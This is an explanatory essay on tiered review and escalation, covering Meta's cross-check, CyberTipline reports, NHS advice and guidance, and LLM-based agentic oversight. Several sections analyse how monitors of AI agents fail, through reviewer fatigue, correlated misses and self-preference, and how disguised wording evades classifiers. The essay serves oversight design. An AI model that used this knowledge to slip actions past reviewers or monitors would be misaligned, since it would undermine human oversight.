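The Oversight Board made 32 recommendations. It wanted Meta to employ enough reviewers for the posts Meta selected, and to hide or remove the most severe ones while they awaited review. It also wanted Meta to treat journalists and human rights defenders separately from business partners, so that the two groups would not compete for reviewers' time. Finally, it wanted Meta to reserve some expert time for posts by ordinary users.

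Meta was not supposed to shorten the queue by having its algorithm select fewer posts. Its situation differed from the one in which a threshold is raised to suit the staff, because its reviews were much more likely to be useful. Seven or eight of every ten reviews of ordinary posts reversed a mistake, whereas fewer than two in every hundred items flagged by the invented monitor are harmful. When reviews correct mistakes that often, hiring more reviewers makes more sense than sending them fewer cases.

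In its reply, Meta agreed to clear the backlog for listed accounts and to set deadlines for reviews. It said it already removed some extremely severe posts during the wait, although the Board had described posts in the queue as fully accessible. It also said it would explore letting the earlier decision take effect for listed accounts when volumes surged, as it already did for everyone else. But it declined to publish how many views rule-breaking posts received while awaiting review, which would have been the most direct measure of the harm.

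The backlog was gone by mid-2023, according to figures from Meta in the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* (2023). For 90% of cases, the time to resolution was 96% shorter in the first half of 2023 than in the second half of 2022. A case that had taken five days would now take about five hours. Meta also cut a separate list of accounts it had exempted from particular rules by 55%. The 96% figure leaves out a tenth of cases, which could include the longest waits. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from extra reviewers and how much from sending them fewer posts or letting more decisions take effect by default.

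### Reports to the CyberTipline

A company has less reason to worry about a queue when another organisation has to clear it. US law requires online companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs this service, adds what information it can to the reports, and makes them available to police.

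For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed dozens of people at technology companies, police forces and NCMEC. They called the CyberTipline the main line of defence for children exploited online, but reported a widespread belief that it was not living up to its potential. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's summary of the study, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, police were constrained in their ability to "accurately prioritize" reports for investigation.

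NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 21.3 million reports for the year. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 of them, or one in 400, because they were urgent or a child was in imminent danger. More than 10% of the reports from companies did not include enough information to show where the offence had happened, so NCMEC could not send them to a particular local police force.

Amazon's AI division alone submitted about 1.1 million reports in 2025, after scanning data for training AI models. None of them gave police a suspect or a location. People at Amazon later reviewed the reports and found that 99.6% were false alarms and 4,376 were confirmed abuse material, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). At 120 reports a day, one person would need about 40 working years to check all the reports. Amazon now has people confirm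 what its software finds on the public web before it submits a report, so it does more of the checking itself.

Other companies sent reports that may well have concerned real crimes but left out facts the police needed. Only 4% of Grindr's 111,000 reports in 2025 contained any location information, down from 35% the year before, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). More than 90% of X.AI's reports were unusable at first because they included too little information about the user, and the company later resubmitted all its past reports with more detail. Police who gave feedback on Snapchat's reports judged over 80% of them unusable, though officers may be more inclined to comment on a bad report than a good one. A higher threshold would have reduced Amazon's false alarms but would not have added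 the locations missing from Grindr's reports.

A company that fails to report risks breaking the law, while a useless report mostly wastes the time of NCMEC and the police. NCMEC wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley, complaining that many companies "regularly tout" how many reports they submit without disclosing that millions lack basic information. Grassley then opened an inquiry into eight companies that together accounted for 81% of reports. In August 2026 NCMEC told him that all eight had significantly improved. The Senate Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs, credits his inquiry with the improvement but gives no figures for police time saved or children found, so it is hard to tell how much the changes have helped.

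### Thresholds that move with the queue

Even a well-chosen threshold will be wrong some of the time if the numbers of cases and reviewers keep changing. Platforms typically set two fixed thresholds on a post's predicted harm. They remove posts above the upper one, keep posts below the lower one and send the rest to a person. On busy days reviewers can't keep up with the posts sent to them, while on quiet days they have time to spare even though the classifier is making mistakes on posts just outside that range. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) develops a rule that takes account of the review queue each time a post arrives.

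Predicted harm is also a poor guide to how much a review would help. For example, two types of post could both be neutral on average. Posts of the first type are all close to neutral, so little is lost whether the platform keeps or removes them. Half the posts of the second type are vicious threats, and the other half are valuable reports about such threats. A reviewer can do more good with the second type, because any automatic decision about it will be badly wrong half the time. A rule based on the average treats the two types alike.

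Lykouris and Weng compare the loss that a review would avoid with the delay it would add for other posts. For each type of post, the platform works out the expected loss per hour if it keeps the post and if it removes it. Let *r* be the smaller of the two, *L* the number of hours for which people will view the post, and *Q* the number of posts of the same type already waiting. Without a review, the expected loss is *r* × *L*. The platform sends the post to a reviewer if

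*w* × *r* × *L* > *Q*,

where the weight *w* sets how much delay the platform will accept to avoid a given loss. Suppose *w* is 10 and people view posts for 20 hours. If *r* is 0.3, the post goes to review as long as fewer than 60 similar posts are waiting. If *r* is 0.05, it goes only when fewer than 10 are waiting. Reviewers then take the next post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how long such posts take to review.

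Lykouris and Weng proved that this rule loses more than an ideal policy with the same reviewers by an amount that grows no faster than the square root of the time posts stay in view. If the platform leaves everything to the classifier, or sends everything to people, this excess loss can grow in direct proportion to that time. If posts circulate for 100 times as long, the excess loss could become roughly 10 times as large under the rule and 100 times as large under either alternative. In their simulations, the rule also did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

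The classifier learns only from posts that people have reviewed, so it cannot learn about any types of post that a long queue keeps from reviewers. A second version of the rule therefore reserves one priority place for a post whose review would improve later decisions.

A developer could apply the same comparison to an AI agent's actions, replacing *r* × *L* with the damage an action might do if nobody reviews it. The same command might then go to a reviewer on a quiet morning but run unreviewed on a busy afternoon. That seems a sensible use of reviewers' time when the worst outcome is a botched edit, but for deleting customer records, most organisations would probably want a fixed rule and enough staff to carry it out.

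The mathematics also assumes that a person who reviews a post always judges it correctly, however many posts came before it.

### Reviewers who tire

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption and asks what happens if reviewers of an AI agent's actions become less reliable as the cases mount up. If *n* is the number of cases a reviewer has handled so far, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

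reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of cases exceeds their capacity, *C*. Each further case lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the catch rate is 100% at the 25th case, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

Turan applied this formula to 125 actions by coding agents, which he had labelled by hand. Most were deliberately hard to judge. Simple rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, while the others ran automatically. A dangerous action could get through if the monitor did not escalate it or the tired reviewer missed it. Turan tried different thresholds and found the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

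| Reviewer capacity (*C*) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three rows, the safest escalation rate is well below 100%. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer who receives every escalation handles about half of the 125 actions at the 20% floor.

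The fatigue curve is an assumption, and the result comes from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan acknowledges this and relies only on the general pattern that escalation helps up to a point and then does harm. Real reviewers' reliability might decline more gradually or recover after a break, and they make mistakes even when fresh. Users approve nearly every permission prompt, which suggests that heavy load matters but does not show the shape of the curve.

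The effect of extra escalations also depends on the order of review. In Turan's model, they do damage only when harmless actions are reviewed before dangerous ones and tire the reviewer. If the reviewer could take the highest scores first, a lower threshold would only add cases to the end of the list. Even a reviewer at the 20% floor would catch some of the dangerous ones there, so escalating everything would again be the safest policy, though it would take more of the reviewer's time. A team can sort its queue this way if it reviews actions after they have run, but not if it has to approve each action as an agent proposes it. The case for escalating less is therefore strongest when actions need approval before they run.

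### Load limits, queue age and time per case

An organisation can work out how many cases its reviewers can judge well in a day and set a threshold that normally escalates somewhat fewer. In the example of 100,000 actions, each reviewer handles 120 cases. On Turan's curve with a capacity of 50, a reviewer with that load would catch about 66% of the harmful actions. Limiting the load to 60 cases would raise this to 98%, but the organisation would need twice as many reviewers for the same number of cases. Since the curve is invented, a team should compare its own reviewers' accuracy early and late in a shift before setting a limit.

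Tiered oversight also requires tracking how long cases have been waiting. An average can hide long delays, as it did at Meta, where the mean wait was just over five days but one post waited 222. The age of the oldest case at each level of severity and the share of cases past their deadline give better warning. Someone must also decide in advance what happens when a deadline passes. Meta's two queues had opposite defaults, and both did harm because they applied to severe and trivial posts alike. If nobody reviews an AI agent's request in time, it would make sense to refuse an irreversible action and allow an edit that the user can undo.

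Reviewers under pressure can clear a queue by reading less, so a short queue is not always a good sign. If the five reviewers got through all 1,000 flags in an eight-hour day, they would have less than two and a half minutes for each case instead of four. The backlog would disappear, and a manager who watched only the queue would not notice the shorter reviews. Experienced reviewers handle familiar cases quickly, so the useful comparison is between similar cases on busy and quiet days. If the time per case falls sharply whenever the queue grows, the team needs more reviewers or a higher threshold, even if it is meeting every deadline.

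## Passing a case from one tier to the next

A reviewer with plenty of time can still misjudge a case that arrives without the facts needed to decide it. The police who received Grindr's reports usually had no location to start from, and adding officers would not have solved that problem.

The next reviewer needs the evidence itself, the reason the case was flagged, and the question the first reviewer couldn't settle. Someone also has to be responsible for the case while it waits. Suppose a monitor stops a coding agent that is about to delete a folder. A useful handover would include the exact command, the folder's contents, and the user's instruction, perhaps "clean up the old tests". It would also give the reason for the flag, which is that the folder has no backup, and the unresolved question of whether the user meant this folder. It would name the person responsible for getting an answer,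 and the agent would delete nothing until that answer arrived. A reviewer who gets only a risk score of 0.87 has to reconstruct all this alone, and after a long day may approve the command without doing so.

GPs and hospital specialists in England hand over hundreds of thousands of cases a month, and the NHS changed the process in 2026.

### Advice and guidance

Since 2015, English GPs who are unsure about a patient have been able to write to a hospital specialist before or instead of making a referral. The NHS calls this advice and guidance. Most requests go through the e-Referral Service, the online system that also carries referrals. The specialist answers the question or, if the GP has allowed it, turns the request into a referral. *Electronic patient record systems*, an August 2026 report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), reports around 300,000 requests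 in February 2026, double the figure for April 2022.

A quick answer to a GP's request for advice can spare the patient months of waiting for an appointment that would have changed nothing. But a slow answer can be worse than a slow referral, because a request made before referral does not start the clock that the NHS uses to measure waits for treatment, under NHS England's *Advice and guidance operational delivery framework for integrated care boards* (2025). If a GP waits six weeks for a reply, those weeks are not counted in the patient's recorded wait.

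The single point of access goes further by having the hospital decide between advice and referral, a choice the GP normally made before. Each hospital specialty gets one digital inbox for advice requests and planned referrals, except urgent referrals for suspected cancer. A team led by consultants, the senior hospital specialists, reviews everything in it. According to NHS England, quoted in Pulse, a magazine for GPs, this triage will determine whether a patient gets an appointment, goes straight for tests, or stays with the GP, who receives advice. NHS England wanted hospitals to review cases this way in ten specialties by October 2026. The first practical guide to setting up the system, which covered gastroenterology, appeared on 20 November, according to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Elective Single Point of Access clinical toolkit* (2026).

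In April, Amanda Doyle, NHS England's director for primary care, made the case for the change in a letter to practices, *Specialist advice and elective single point of access*. Patients would get a specialist's assessment and a clear next step within five working days, or two for urgent referrals. The reply would come from a named consultant or a team working under one. If the specialists wanted tests as part of their own assessment, the hospital would arrange them and act on the results. Doyle wrote that the clinical threshold for referral had not changed and that there was no national target for diverting referrals. A GP who received advice but still thought the patient needed to be seen should have a clear way to insist.

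The Royal College of GPs welcomed these assurances, Pulse reported. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, remained wary. It warned in its *GPCE updated guidance on Advice and Guidance (A&G)* (2026) that hospitals must not use advice to delay or deflect referrals, or to pass unfunded work to GPs, and that responsibility must be clear at every stage. It told GPs who want a consultation to say so plainly in the referral, and to object in writing if they get advice instead. Kate Bramall, the BMA's GP leader, also warned that doctors who had never seen the patient could influence decisions, according to GB News' *NHS patients facing longer waiting times*.

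Bramall's objection applies to any system of tiers. A consultant knows more about the disease than the GP, but the GP has examined the patient, heard the story and perhaps noticed that someone who never complains is worried. A higher tier judges better only if the lower tier passes on what it saw along with the case.

In a June 2026 survey described in the Royal College of Physicians' *HSSIB research demonstrates need for advice and guidance inclusion*, 47% of the hospital physicians who gave advice had no time set aside for it, and many did it in the evenings and at weekends. About 89% of physicians had no formal training in it, and 70% said they sometimes or often received requests unsuitable for this route, including some for patients who needed urgent treatment. HSSIB heard that a well-written request takes about ten minutes to answer. At that rate, 300,000 requests a month would occupy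 roughly 300 doctors full time, even if every request were well written.

### Delayed and missed diagnoses

HSSIB found strong support for advice and guidance where GPs and specialists had designed it together and given it enough staff. GPs valued replies that came quickly, answered the question and explained what to do if the patient did not improve. Most requests got a first reply within two working days, but some took months, and in May 2026 about 15% took more than ten working days.

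Many handovers between GPs and specialists lacked basic information. Requests ranged from one short question in a text box to a patient's entire record, and specialists sometimes couldn't tell what the GP was asking. Some answered without access to the patient's full history. Their replies could be just as poor. Some told GPs to "treat and re-refer" without saying how long to wait or what should prompt the second referral, so the escalation rule had no threshold. Others asked GPs to order unfamiliar tests and interpret the results themselves.

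The investigators described three patients in detail. One was a man with epilepsy whose GP asked a neurologist for advice after he had repeated seizures. After a month with no reply, the GP sent an urgent referral, which went unanswered for more than six weeks. The man had a seizure at home and died. The coroner cited the delays among several factors in his care. Wilkinson (2026), in *Pause to A&G expansion urged over patient safety concerns*, reports a second death, that of a patient waiting for heart treatment.

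Another GP suspected skin cancer and referred the patient several times. Each time, the referral had to go through the advice system, and a specialist replied with advice based on a photograph. More than six months passed before a specialist saw the patient and diagnosed melanoma, which by then was more advanced. A system that tracked repeat referrals might have treated them as evidence. NHS policy encourages this elsewhere. Under Jess's Rule, named after a woman who died of cancer after repeated visits to her GP, practices are asked to think again when a patient comes back a third time with the same unexplained problem.

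In the third case, a GP asked urologists about blood in a patient's urine. The urologists turned the request into a referral, then decided the GP should do more tests and refer her again if necessary. In the process someone accidentally cancelled the referral, and neither the GP nor the patient heard about it. The GP and the urologists could each reasonably have believed that the other was looking after her. Six months later the patient sought help again and turned out to have womb cancer.

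These cases are good evidence of how handovers fail, but not of how often they fail, and a rate of harm can't be calculated from them. GPs and their staff made more than 8.5 million requests between 2023 and 2025, and the national reporting system contains few incidents. But general practices often don't report incidents, and the system has no category for this kind, so dividing incidents by requests would probably understate the rate. HSSIB also began its inquiry because people had raised concerns, and it did not examine the harm that patients suffer in ordinary queues for appointments, which the new system is meant to reduce.

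Local practice had departed from national policy. Some areas required GPs to ask for advice before they could refer a patient, even for some suspected cancers. GPs had told Pulse that specialists were downgrading cancer referrals to requests for advice, and one hospital moved to stop its consultants from downgrading referrals.

HSSIB recommended a rapid evaluation, and said its findings should be acted on before the NHS expanded the service further. It also recommended standard templates for requests and replies. In a response dated 26 October, which HSSIB published, NHS England and the health department said an evaluation was under way, with interim findings due in December 2026 and a final report in summer 2027. The October deadline for the single point of access had already passed.

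Poor replies also affect which cases people escalate. A qualitative study summarised in BJGP Life's *Episode 247* (2026) found that GPs and their colleagues ask for advice when they expect a prompt and useful answer, and hesitate when they expect the reply to bring them extra work. A specialist team that answers badly may therefore see fewer requests and conclude that demand has fallen.

### Referrals that vanish after 180 days

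Even a complete and well-argued referral can get lost. Hospitals manage referrals through worklists in the e-Referral Service, and a referral leaves a worklist when someone acts on it, for example by booking an appointment. HSSIB's *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (October 2026) found that referrals also leave automatically after 180 days without any action. The designers added this limit because very long worklists could slow the system down. The investigators found missing referrals that the hospitals had not noticed were gone. Some had reached the 180-day limit before the patient had an appointment, and others had disappeared for no known reason.

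Princess Alexandra Hospital, a trust in Essex, found that more than 2,300 patients had dropped off its list of people it had no appointment slot for. According to Patient Safety Learning's *650 patients reviewed for harm after dropping off waiting list*, the trust believed 650 of them were still waiting, some for more than 15 months. It offered them new appointments and began checking whether the delay had harmed them.

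Under the 180-day limit, a long silence counts as a sign that a case is finished. In a hospital short of appointments, the silence more likely means that nobody has got to the patient yet. The limit therefore removes the people who have waited longest, most often where the queue is worst.

Patients often discover the loss themselves. In a Healthwatch England poll of 2,622 adults, one referral in seven had gone missing, been rejected or never been sent (*Thousands of patients see NHS hospital referrals lost in 'black hole'*, The Independent, 2025). Seven in ten of the people affected found out only by chasing the NHS. The one-in-seven figure includes rejected referrals, so it overstates how many were lost, but a rejection the patient never hears about has much the same effect. Healthwatch England asked for more trained administrative staff to keep patients informed (*Referrals*, 2025).

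HSSIB met GPs and hospital staff who had set themselves reminders or kept their own spreadsheets as a safeguard, because the official system did not reliably alert them when a specialist replied or declined a referral. A better design would leave the sender responsible until the receiver explicitly accepts the case. An expired deadline would then alert both of them instead of deleting the entry. The same design would suit flags from an AI monitor. If the software discards any flag that nobody has opened within a week, it also removes the evidence that the team could not keep up.

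### Review in series and in parallel

Even with perfect handovers, someone must still decide how much weight to give each reviewer's judgment. With a single point of access, a patient normally gets an appointment only if the GP refers and the hospital team agrees. This is review in series, where a case gets through only if every tier flags it. In parallel review, a case gets through if any one reviewer flags it.

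Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 cases are bad, and that two reviewers each catch 90% of bad cases and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. In series, the second reviewer sees only the cases the first flagged, including 90 bad ones, and confirms 81 of them. In parallel, the second reviewer sees the cases the first closed, including 10 bad ones, and catches nine, so together they catch 99.

Both results assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, so the second is no more likely to miss a case because the first missed it. Suppose instead that the second reviewer copies the first's verdict in half the cases and judges the rest independently.

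| Design | Bad cases escalated, of 100 | Harmless cases escalated, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90 | 495 |
| Series, independent | 81 | 25 |
| Series, half copied | 85.5 | 260 |
| Parallel, independent | 99 | 965 |
| Parallel, half copied | 94.5 | 730 |

Copying makes both designs perform more like a single reviewer, though the organisation still pays for two. If *m* is the share of bad cases that both reviewers would miss, series review catches 80% + *m*, and parallel review catches 100% − *m*. If the reviewers' misses are independent, *m* is 1%. If they always miss the same cases, *m* is 10% and both designs catch 90%.

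If the reviewers are independent, switching from series to parallel catches 18 more bad cases and adds 940 false alarms. The switch is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 52 times as bad as a needless escalation. That ratio doesn't count the extra reading for the second reviewer, who sees 585 cases in series and 9,415 in parallel.

If GPs really can insist on a referral, as Doyle promises, a consultant's refusal is only advice and a mistaken refusal need not be final. But the review is still in series, even under a policy that lets GPs insist, if a second referral just brings back the same advice, as it did for the patient with melanoma.

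Breast screening in England uses something closer to parallel review. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and if they disagree about recalling her for more tests, a third reader or a panel usually decides. At some centres the second reader can see the first reader's verdict. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2022) compared these centres with others that hid the verdict, using records from a large English trial. When the first reader had recalled a woman, a second reader who could see this was more likely to recall her too. Centres that hid the verdict recalled slightly fewer women overall, with no clear difference in the cancers they found.

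The centres were not randomly assigned to show or hide the verdict, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. The pattern still makes sense, because a case skips the third opinion when both readers choose recall. A second reader who goes along with a false alarm therefore removes the check that might have caught it. The harm was probably more unnecessary tests rather than more missed cancers.

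The handover is hard to design because the next reviewer needs to know why a case was escalated, but knowing the first reviewer's opinion makes an independent judgment less likely. One compromise is to show the second reviewer the evidence and the open question, record their answer, and only then reveal what the first reviewer thought. This takes longer, and in a series design the second reviewer still knows that someone below found the case suspicious.

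### Tiered Agentic Oversight

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, modelled a system of AI reviewers on a hospital's hierarchy. The system checks medical questions and requests for safety risks. One language model reads the case and chooses the roles needed to review it, such as nurse, family doctor or cardiologist. Another assigns agents in those roles to three tiers, with simpler cases starting at the lowest. Each agent returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, its written reasoning, and a yes or no on whether to escalate. This is a better handover than a bare score, though nothing requires the agent to state the question it couldn't answer.

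A case is a candidate for the next tier if any one agent in a tier recommends escalation, or if the agents discuss the case and agree to escalate it. The higher tier can then accept the case or send it back with feedback, much as a consultant returns a referral with advice. Review is therefore parallel within a tier and, where the higher tier uses its veto, in series between tiers. A case can move up only if the system recruited an agent for the higher tier at the start. At the end, another agent reads all the opinions and discussion summaries and gives the final assessment.

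The system can also request human review, and it often did so even when its agents' confidence was high. When confidence was above 0.90, the agents had usually rated the case as high or critical risk. That seems right, since an agent can escalate a case precisely because it is confident that the case is dangerous.

Kim and colleagues report that their system beat the alternatives on four of five safety benchmarks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, it scored 62.0% on a test of triage decisions, against 57.1% for the best alternatives. On a set of medical prompts designed to provoke bad answers, it responded appropriately 64.6% of the time, against 60.6% for a method in which models debate. The reported uncertainties are 3.8 and 2.6 points, so this second gap could easily be chance. The result on medical ethics is harder to interpret because the paper describes the score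 as a measure of harmfulness, where lower is safer, but ranks the highest score best.

Removing the lowest tier did more damage than removing either of the others, which fits the arithmetic of series review. But that experiment used the medical ethics benchmark, whose scale is confusing. In a separate comparison, putting the most capable models in the lowest tier worked nearly as well as using them in every tier. Kim and colleagues recommend this arrangement as efficient, although tiered systems usually have the cheapest reviewer see every case. Where only a few cases in a hundred go up, the lowest tier accounts for nearly all the cost, so a developer would save little by spending less on the tiers above.

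Kim and colleagues also tested the system with clinicians. Feedback from doctors raised its accuracy on triage cases from 40% to 60%, and they report that it corrected mistakes without making right answers wrong. The system had scored 62% on the triage benchmark without doctors, so the clinician study apparently used harder cases or a weaker model. The result suggests that a human tier can help where the AI tiers do badly, but it doesn't show how much doctors would add to the system at its best.

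In the main comparison, every agent ran on the same model, so a "cardiologist" and a "nurse" probably shared many blind spots. Using separate agents still seemed to help, because a single agent that played all the roles in turn scored only 55.1% on triage. The difference may come from discussion between the agents or from each agent starting afresh, but neither gives the second reviewer knowledge that the first lacked.

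Another reason to doubt that one model can review another independently is that language models tend to favour their own output when grading text. A model reviewing an agent built on the same model may likewise approve an action because it would have done the same. This tendency concerns grading text, and a model that overrates its own writing could still notice that the agent was about to delete a customer database. But it is a reason to measure a reviewer's independence rather than assume it.

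To measure *m*, a team can give both reviewers the same 200 actions that it knows to be harmful, without letting either see the other's verdicts. If each misses 20 and their errors are independent, they should both miss about two of the same actions. If they miss 12 of the same actions, *m* is 6% instead of 1%, and parallel review would catch 94% of harmful actions rather than 99%. A model from another developer might share fewer misses, but it may have learned from much the same text, so the team should run the same test on it before assuming that its misses differ.

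## How escalation thresholds are gamed

Some escalation failures happen because people know roughly where a threshold lies and game it. They change their behaviour or records to get the result they want from the rule without serving its purpose. This is deliberate, unlike failures caused by tired reviewers, lost letters or badly chosen thresholds. The author of a post can game a classifier, a doctor can game a hospital's queue, a moderator can game an audit, and a hospital can game its own waiting times. They have different motives and leave different traces in the data.

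### Wording that stays below the threshold

A text classifier flags only what it recognises, so an author who changes a few letters may avoid it while readers still understand. In the 2010s, Instagram stopped returning search results for tags that promoted eating disorders, and users respelled the tags (Flow, *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*, 2018). *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) examined more than two million posts from the pro-eating-disorder community and found that variant spellings grew more frequent over time.

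An earlier study, *Thyghgapp*, covered 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), posts under the respelled tags discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than the wider community did. The most distressed users may have been the first to change their spelling, so the difference doesn't prove that the ban made anyone worse. But a filter based on the old tags missed the posts that most needed attention. Some users later dropped tags and other written clues, which left almost nothing for a text filter to detect.

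But disguising a post can also make it harder to understand. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) disguised 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways at five strengths, then gave the resulting 700 versions to seven language models. The models had to spot the disinformation in one experiment and recover the original words in the other. Heavier disguise generally made both tasks harder. For the model that Fillies and colleagues analysed most closely, the disguises that hid disinformation best also tended to make the original words hardest to recover. An author who wants to reach strangers therefore can't disguise a post very heavily. A close community can use heavier disguise because its members share the code, which fits what happened on Instagram. Because the experiments tested only language models, they don't show how much disguise would stop human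 readers from understanding a post.

This kind of gaming is hard to detect from the flagged cases alone. In the invented example of 10,000 cases, the first tier passed up 80 of 100 bad cases along with 495 harmless ones. Suppose the people who wrote 40 of those 80 posts switch to a spelling that the first tier misses. Reviewers now find 40 violations among 535 flags. If the number of bad posts had really halved, they would find 40 among about 538. A manager who sees only the flags can't tell whether people are posting fewer violations or evading the first tier. User reports can help, because they should fall if there are fewer bad posts but hold steady if only the spelling has changed.

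### Mass reporting

Users can also push someone else's harmless post above a threshold. Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques* warns that people may report content dishonestly to get a platform to censor someone they dislike, and recommends treating user reports as warnings to be followed by a more robust review. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who flag posts, cites Carolina Are's work on flagging "as a silencing tool" on Instagram and TikTok.

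Organised reporting can get a harmless post removed even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose each review of a harmless post has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a violation. If 20 people report the post, each report starts a new review, and a single finding of a violation is enough to remove it. The chance of removal is then 64%, provided the reviewers err independently. The disagreement between two reviewers over the Pakistani parliament speech shows how a second review can reverse a correct first one.

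A platform can prevent this by merging all reports of a post into one case. Merging doesn't help if the number of reports decides how soon a reviewer sees the post, or if the platform hides posts while they wait for review. When posts are hidden, the campaign succeeds even if the reviewer makes no mistake. Meta's cross-check gave listed accounts some protection through extra reviews, but a campaign could still target anyone not on the list.

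How often this happens is unclear, partly because a campaign and a burst of honest outrage both produce many reports within hours. The reporters' history is more informative than their number. Strangers shocked by the same post have probably not reported the same people before, whereas members of a campaign may have done so many times, with reviewers rejecting most of their complaints. Giving less weight to reporters with that history reduces the problem, but it may also silence a persecuted group whose members rightly report the same abuser repeatedly.

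### Urgent referrals that could have waited

A doctor who marks a letter "urgent" can cut a patient's wait from months to days. *The Appropriateness and End Outcomes of Urgent Referrals* (Johnston, Murdie and Murphy, 2024) reviewed all 92 urgent referrals that an Edinburgh psychiatry department received over three months in 2023. The urgent route was for patients who needed an appointment within five days. At triage, staff agreed that only 12% were urgent.

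Local guidance lists reasons to consider urgent referral, and 35% of the letters contained at least one. At least 21 patients therefore had such a reason and still failed triage. For these patients, the hospital seems to have applied a stricter threshold than a GP would expect from the guidance, which weakens the case for widespread exaggeration.

Studies elsewhere have found similar mismatches. In *Adequacy of electronic and in-person referrals to endocrinology*, more than half of the in-person referrals that primary care doctors had marked as priority did not meet the criteria. The researchers cite earlier work attributing such errors to uncertain diagnoses, patients' expectations and poor access to tests. *The Role of Homogeneous Waiting Group Criteria in Patient Referrals* surveyed specialists in South Tyrol, Italy. About 48% thought at least three in ten priority or urgent referrals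 from GPs could have waited. When naming the most common reasons for inappropriate referrals of any kind, 17.7% cited pressure from patients and 7.8% cited long waiting times, the reason closest to gaming a queue.

All three measure whether the receiving side agreed with the label, not what the referring doctor believed, so they can't give a rate of gaming. They can't give an upper limit either, because if a doctor exaggerates convincingly, the letter will pass triage and count as appropriate.

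Many clinicians who refer too much are short of time or afraid of blame, not trying to jump a queue. In *Primary Care Physicians' Experiences With and Adaptations to Time Constraints*, almost all the physicians admitted ordering tests or referrals that they would not have thought necessary with more time for each patient. *Are all referrals necessary?* reports that maternity staff in Dar es Salaam said they sometimes referred patients they could have managed, to avoid delays and blame. More time would help the first group and fairer treatment after a bad outcome might help the second, but an audit for dishonesty would help neither.

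Gaming differs from caution most clearly in the facts a GP reports in the referral letter. A cautious GP writes that cancer is unlikely but hard to exclude, which is consistent with the appointment notes, while a GP who games the queue might report weight loss that isn't in the notes. Comparing a sample of letters with the notes would therefore reveal more than counting rejected referrals. A rise in urgent referrals whenever the routine queue grows is weaker evidence of gaming, because an honest GP may also decide that a patient who could safely wait six weeks can't safely wait a year.

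Even a little exaggeration can spread. Suppose a clinic has 20 urgent appointments and 18 truly urgent patients a week. If GPs upgrade seven routine patients each week, 25 people compete for the 20 places and the queue grows by five a week. After eight weeks, 40 people are waiting and a new patient faces a two-week delay on a route meant to take five days, which gives GPs who never exaggerated before a reason to start.

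### Moderators and their auditors

Reviewers can game a rule too, if their employer scores them on how often they agree with an auditor. The score is supposed to measure good judgment, but it rewards reviewers for predicting the auditor's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

Suppose 100 borderline posts include 60 real violations, and a strict auditor would remove all 60 plus 30 harmless posts. A moderator who judged every post correctly would agree with the auditor on 70 of them. One who removed all 100 without reading them would agree on 90. If a bonus or a job depends on the agreement rate, a careful moderator has a strong incentive to remove more posts and read them less carefully.

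It is easier to show that moderators have an incentive to guess the auditor's opinion than to show that they do so, because a moderator who guesses that opinion makes the same decision as one who shares it. People can also drift toward another reviewer's verdict when they aren't being scored, as some second readers in breast screening seem to have done. A platform could test for guessing by telling moderators which auditor will mark a batch of posts. If their decisions change depending on who the auditor is, they are predicting the auditor's answers. Another sign is that the agreement score rises while a separate panel, which doesn't know the auditor's answers, finds as many mistakes as before.

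In a tiered system, moderators who all try to match the same auditor will disagree less often, so fewer hard cases will stand out. The disagreement between two reviewers over the parliament speech, for example, was the best evidence that the post needed an expert. These moderators will also tend to miss the same violations, which makes a second reviewer less useful.

### Hospitals under "targets and terror"

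The best evidence of gaming by organisations comes from the English NHS in the early 2000s. From 2001 the government published a yearly star rating for each NHS organisation, based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which mattered most. Managers whose organisations did badly faced public shame and a greater risk of losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called this system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet production targets.

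The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In March 2003 almost nobody in England was on record as having waited more than a year for planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. Some of the improvement was probably real, since auditors found that shorter A&E stays had made patients more satisfied.

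Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. If response times are recorded accurately, the number of calls should fall gradually after the peak, with no jump at eight minutes. Bevan and Hood show a chart with a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it, which strongly suggests that someone had reclassified slower responses. An official inquiry found evidence of "corrected" times in a third of ambulance trusts.

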